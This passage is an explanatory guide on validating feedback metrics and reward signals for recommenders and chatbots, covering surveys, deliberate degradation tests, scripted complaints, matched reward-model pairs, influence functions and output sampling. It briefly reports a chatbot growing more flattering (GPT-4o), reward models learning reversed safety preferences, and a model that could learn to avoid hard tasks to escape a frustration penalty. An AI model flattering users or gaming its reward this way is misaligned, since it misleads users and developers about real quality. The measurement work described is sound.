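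People who answer surveys also differ from those who don't, which can hide a reversed signal. Microsoft's *STEDII Properties of a Good Metric* notes that people who are neither very happy nor very unhappy tend to respond less. In the example above, suppose people who have just sent an angry reply are a quarter as likely as everyone else to answer the survey. Among the answers about politics, the share of dissatisfied readers who replied would then fall from 10% to 2.7%, below the 4% for satisfied readers, so replies would seem to indicate satisfaction.

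*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) warns that predicted survey answers are only proxies and that platforms must keep comparing them with real ones. Predicted answers are especially unsuitable for checking whether a signal has the wrong sign, because a model that uses replies to predict satisfaction may produce a correlation between the two that real answers wouldn't show.

Even a perfect survey measures only what people think. If an assistant wrongly approved removing a wall, the homeowner would report being satisfied until the ceiling sagged.

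### Making the product worse on purpose

If a metric measures how well a product serves people, it should fall when engineers make the product worse. Microsoft recommends checking particularly important metrics with A/B tests whose outcome is certain. The Bing bug was an accidental test of this kind, and the number of queries failed because it rose when the product got worse.

Arkhipova, Grauer and colleagues (2015), in *Search Engine Evaluation based on Search Engine Switching Prediction*, ran eight such tests on users of Yandex, a Russian search engine. Three made the service worse: one swapped two random results between positions 2 and 9, one brought back a year-old ranking formula, and one worsened the special results, such as images, that appear among the ordinary links. The other five were improvements. The researchers then counted how often each metric changed significantly, and in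 which direction:

| Metric | Right direction | Wrong direction | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Predicted chance of switching to another search engine | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Share of searches without a click | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Time to first click | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Time to first click improved when the special results were made worse, so an engineer who trusted it would have kept the worse results. Sessions per user was never wrong, but it changed significantly in only two tests and detected none of the three deliberate degradations. In three other tests, both groups got the same search engine, and no metric showed a difference.

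*Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) describes a trade-off between detecting small changes and getting their direction right. A metric can therefore be reliable but too insensitive to be much use.

A company with a long history of experiments can test metrics on past degradations instead of creating some new ones. *Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016) describes how Bing tests metrics on more than 100 past experiments, including some with bugs that harmed users. A panel labels each experiment as good or bad for users. It looks at user studies and complaints as well as existing metrics, because labels based only on those metrics would favour them.

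Analysts then count the experiments in which a metric changed significantly. N₊ is the number in which it rose after a good change or fell after a bad one, N₋ is the number in which it did the opposite, and N is the number of all labelled experiments:

agreement = (larger of N₊ and N₋) / N

Suppose the number of queries per user changed significantly in 30 of 100 experiments, with N₊ = 6 and N₋ = 24. The agreement is 0.24. The metric should count as negative because N₋ is larger. At Bing, queries per user, queries per session and clicks on advertisements were all negative.

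Analysts can also use the same data to improve a metric. When Bing's analysts changed "time to first click" to ignore clicks from which the user returned within 30 seconds, its agreement with the labels tripled. Labelling the experiments is slow and expensive, but the company can reuse the labels for every new metric.

Some harms take a long time to appear. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook removed some quality rules from the ranking for a random group of users, which mainly affected clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, so a test that ended then would have suggested that clickbait was good for the product. After two years, they were less active.

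Passing one test also doesn't validate a metric for other kinds of harm. A chatbot developer could give a small group of users the second-best of several draft answers and check that thumbs-up ratings fall. The ratings probably would fall, but they might still rise if the answers became more flattering, as happened with GPT-4o.

Experiments that briefly worsen a service also have ethical limits. *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale* defends them because of what a company can learn, which is reasonable when the experiment makes a page slightly slower but not when it gives someone the wrong dose of medicine.

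### Sending complaints and tracing them

Auditors can find out what a platform does with a complaint by comparing test accounts or volunteers who complain with similar ones who don't, as the earlier audits of YouTube and TikTok did.

To detect a change in how often a topic appears, each group needs roughly

number of recommendations = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the topic's average share of recommendations and d is the difference between the groups. If complaints reduce the topic from 10% to 8%, this comes to about 3,300 recommendations per group. The real number is higher, because recommendations to one account tend to resemble each other.

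The same design can test implicit feedback. One set of accounts could reply angrily to insults aimed at cyclists, another could reply with praise, and a third could scroll past. If the first two sets are then shown more insults than the third, the platform is probably treating any reply as interest.

This works less well for a chatbot that learns from everyone, since a few test accounts would hardly change it. Its developer can instead send scripted complaints through the real app, look up what training would have received, and delete the test data. The results might look like this:

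| How the tester complained | Recorded as negative | Recorded as positive | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed thumbs-down (100 tests) | 97 | 0 | 3 |
| Typed a correction (100 tests) | 55 | 20 | 25 |
| Complained, then closed the app at once (100 tests) | 10 | 0 | 90 |

The typed corrections show negative feedback being recorded as positive, while the last row shows that some complaints are missing. Fixing only the message classifier wouldn't recover those complaints, because most of them probably never reached it.

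Scripted complaints can miss problems that real ones would reveal, because testers tend to write clearly and stay on the subject, while real users are often vague. The test also treats every complaint as justified, so it can't show whether the complaints should influence training.

### Testing the reward model with matched pairs

Some reward models and classifiers read the user's next message. A developer can test one with pairs of conversations that differ only in that message:

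| Should score higher | Should score lower | Error the pair can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| "Perfect, thanks" | "I said size 9" | Any reply counts as approval |
| "Thanks, I'll order them now" | "Thanks for trying, I'll look elsewhere" | Politeness counts as approval |
| "Great" | A detailed complaint of five sentences | Length counts as approval |

The pairs should cover every important topic, with a separate score for each. With 50 pairs on a topic, random guessing will order about 25 correctly, and 35 or more only about 0.3% of the time. A score near 25 means the model can't distinguish praise from complaint on that topic, while a score near zero means it can but has the sign reversed.

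An overall score could hide a reversed signal in one topic. If a model orders 48 of 50 pairs correctly on each of nine topics but only 5 of 50 on medicine, its overall score is still 87%.

Most reward models read only the question and the answer, so each test pair must consist of two answers that differ only in what people complained about, such as a page of size 9 shoes and the same page in size 8. For the faulty form that swapped labels about children's medicine, a pharmacist could write pairs with the right and the wrong dose, which would make the reward model's preference for the wrong doses obvious. People who know the subject should decide which answer is better, because judge models often prefer answers that still contain the fault.

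Researchers can also look inside a chatbot after training. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* describes probes, small models that use a chatbot's internal activity to estimate what feedback it has learned to predict. The researchers compare these estimates with the true feedback. A mismatch can show that the chatbot learned something different from the feedback, but not that the feedback itself was wrong.

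Matched pairs reveal the order of the scores, not whether the reward model has the right weight compared with other rewards.

### Tracing suspect preference labels

Influence functions estimate how each training label affects a model's errors on a small set of labels that the developer trusts. They use gradients, which describe how an error changes when each of the model's parameters changes. If g_label is the gradient for one training label and g_trusted is the gradient for the trusted set, a small training step of size s on that label changes the error on the trusted set by about

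−s × (g_label · g_trusted)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the label reduces the error on the trusted set. If they point in opposite directions, the error grows and the label is suspect. The full formula also adjusts for how the rest of the training data constrains the parameters, which takes much more computation.

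Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used this to look for labels in HH-RLHF that favoured an answer just because it was long. Their trusted set contained pairs in which the better answer was also short. People then checked the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 random ones:

| Labels checked | Wrong | Right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
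| 100 most suspicious | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The method found wrong labels more than three times as often as random checking. But automatically reversing all 100 suspicious labels would have corrected 47 and made 38 correct ones wrong, so it is better to use the list to choose which labels a person should review.

The trusted set can be small but has to resemble the data being checked. In tests where the researchers reversed some labels to favour long answers, the method worked with only 50 trusted pairs. It ranked a reversed label as more suspicious than an unaltered one about 80% of the time, but only 62% when the trusted pairs came from a different dataset. A trusted set without questions about medicine might therefore not reveal swapped doses.

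Processing 100,000 labels took about 11 hours, compared with 29 for an earlier method. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) also finds the approach promising, but the computation required limited its experiments to one small dataset.

### Finding preferences nobody suspected

To use influence functions, a developer needs some idea of what a good label looks like. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead search for whatever distinguishes the answers people chose from those they rejected.

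The method first turns each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then describes each difference using about 4 out of 32 features. A language model reads examples of each feature and names it, such as "uses emojis" or "refuses user's request". Finally, a statistical model estimates how each feature affects an answer's chance of being preferred, after accounting for length.

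The researchers applied this to seven datasets. On LMArena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. The researchers read examples with high values of this feature and found that the refusals were usually justified and the winning answers often unsafe. In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered the chance by 14 points. A developer who combined the two datasets would be training on contradictory signals.

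A reward model trained on the LMArena votes chose the right answer on only 8.9% of the safety questions in a benchmark where guessing would score 25%. A score so far below chance suggests a reversed signal rather than a missing one. When Movva and colleagues reversed the 1,000 votes in which the refusal feature was strongest, the safety score rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on other skills.

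Another result shows why the names of features aren't enough. In a dataset called Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. The examples suggested that sustainability had nothing to do with the questions. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, because three quarters of the annotators described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability even when somebody asks about it, so the developer may need to add examples where it is relevant.

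*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) also turns preference data into readable principles, by prompting a language model to write them. Movva and colleagues compared this method with their own, which found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, including a preference against refusals that Inverse Constitutional AI missed.

This method would probably miss both the swapped medicine doses and a wrong answer in arithmetic. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct. Even on the remaining questions, the features accounted for only about 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing.

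### Counting what training never receives

To find dropped signals, a developer can count, for each type of task, how many examples enter and leave each stage between the user and training. If 95% of conversations about shoe sizes reach training but only 40% of those about refunds do, someone should read a sample of the missing refund conversations.

The counts also limit how misleading the remaining data can be. If training keeps a share k of the examples and a share q of those are successes, the true success rate lies between

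k × q and k × q + (1 − k)

If training keeps 60% of examples and 90% of those succeed, the true success rate across all examples could be anywhere from 54%, if every discarded example failed, to 94%, if every discarded example succeeded. Checking 100 discarded examples by hand would narrow this range considerably.

A log doesn't include events that never reached it, so the developer needs a second source to count them. In the restaurant example, the phone company's bill would list ten calls while the assistant's log showed four. Microsoft gives a similar example of people with slow connections, who may give up on a page before their device sends any data. It recommends automatic alerts for when a product change alters the share of missing data.

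During training, developers can also track how often a model refuses, asks a question, says goodbye or calls another program. Cursor tracked how often its model edited code, and so noticed that it was asking too many questions. A sudden change in one of these rates doesn't show whether the model has got better or worse, but it shows developers when to start reading the model's output. This method only alerts developers to changes in behaviours they chose to count.

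### Counting frustrated messages

AI developers can also monitor what users write. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked the code of its programming assistant, Claude Code. Part of the code appears to search users' messages for swearing, insults and phrases such as "so frustrating" and "this sucks". Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that the search matches text patterns and doesn't use a language model. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the code, called the result "just a product health metric" that doesn't change how the model responds. Anthropic didn't comment.

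A simple word-list detector will miss "I said size 9" and most polite complaints. It will also flag people swearing at their own code. It can still be useful for comparing releases, because the word list can stay the same across them.

Suppose people use a listed phrase after 2% of failures and 0.1% of successes. If the failure rate rises from 20% to 25%, the share of flagged messages rises from 0.48% to about 0.58%. Detecting this takes roughly 93,000 messages per release, by the formula for comparing two groups, which is easy to collect for a popular product. The detector can measure the trend even though it catches only one failure in fifty.

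The trend in swearing could be misleading if frustrated users stop using the product, since they would also stop swearing at it. The company should therefore compare the trend with the number of users who leave.

### Reading the output

Reading a sample of the model's output is the simplest check and would have exposed OpenAI's sign bug within minutes. Before training, a developer can sort answers by reward and read those at both ends. If the best answers have the lowest rewards, the sign is wrong. During training, someone should read new output at regular intervals and have the authority to stop the run.

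Reviewers should judge the answers before they see the scores. In Wu's experiment, most people accepted a rejected answer as their own choice, so a reviewer who knows that the reward model gave an answer a higher score may too easily find reasons to agree.

If a fault affects a share f of the output, the chance that n random samples contain no example of it is (1 − f)ⁿ. A 95% chance of seeing at least one example takes about 3/f samples:

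| Share of output with the fault | Samples to read |
|---|---|
| 10% | 30 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.07% | 4,300 |

The last row matches OpenAI's estimate of the share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. To find faults that affect so few people, a developer would have to choose conversations likely to contain them instead of sampling at random.

The reader also has to recognise the fault. A polite conversation about a cancelled flight looks like a success unless the reader can check whether the airline's database still contains the booking.

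### Cost and coverage

| Method | Main cost | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random survey | Many invitations for each group | Reactions with the wrong sign, even in one group | Failures that users can't see |
| Deliberate degradation | Worse service for some users | Metrics that rise when service gets worse | Slow harms and harms unlike the one tested |
| Test complaints | Scripts and test accounts | Lost, ignored or reversed complaints | Vague complaints and silence |
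| Matched pairs | Expert time to write them | Topics where scores are in the wrong order | Wrong weights between rewards |
| Influence functions | Trusted labels and computing time | Individual labels that contradict trusted ones | Errors on topics the trusted set leaves out |
| Named features | Some computing and reading | Preferences nobody suspected | Factual errors |
| Counts and rates | Setting up the monitoring | Dropped data and sudden changes in behaviour | Behaviour nobody counts |
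| Reading samples | People's time | Obvious faults of any kind | Rare or hidden faults |

A small team could begin with test complaints, matched pairs and reading, because none of these requires an experiment on users. These methods would catch most errors in code and many in classifiers. To learn what a click or a reply means to users, though, the team has to ask them or run an experiment.

### Checking again after training

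In the earlier example of a feed with one statement and two questions, replies were a good sign before training and a bad one after it. An analyst could have predicted this by looking separately at the posts with the most replies. Training moves the feed towards those posts, and the worse of the two questions already had more replies. The same check works for a reward model. If people's judgments agree with its scores over all answers but not among the highest-scoring ones, further training is likely to make the answers worse.

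A measure can also stop working as a check once it becomes part of the reward. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, told Scientific American that a signal collected for one purpose can end up being used in other parts of a product. She was worried about users' privacy and consent, but this reuse could also make the measurement unreliable. If a developer penalised a model for every frustrated message, the model could learn to avoid the difficult tasks that make people swear, and the number of these messages would fall without the model getting better at those tasks.
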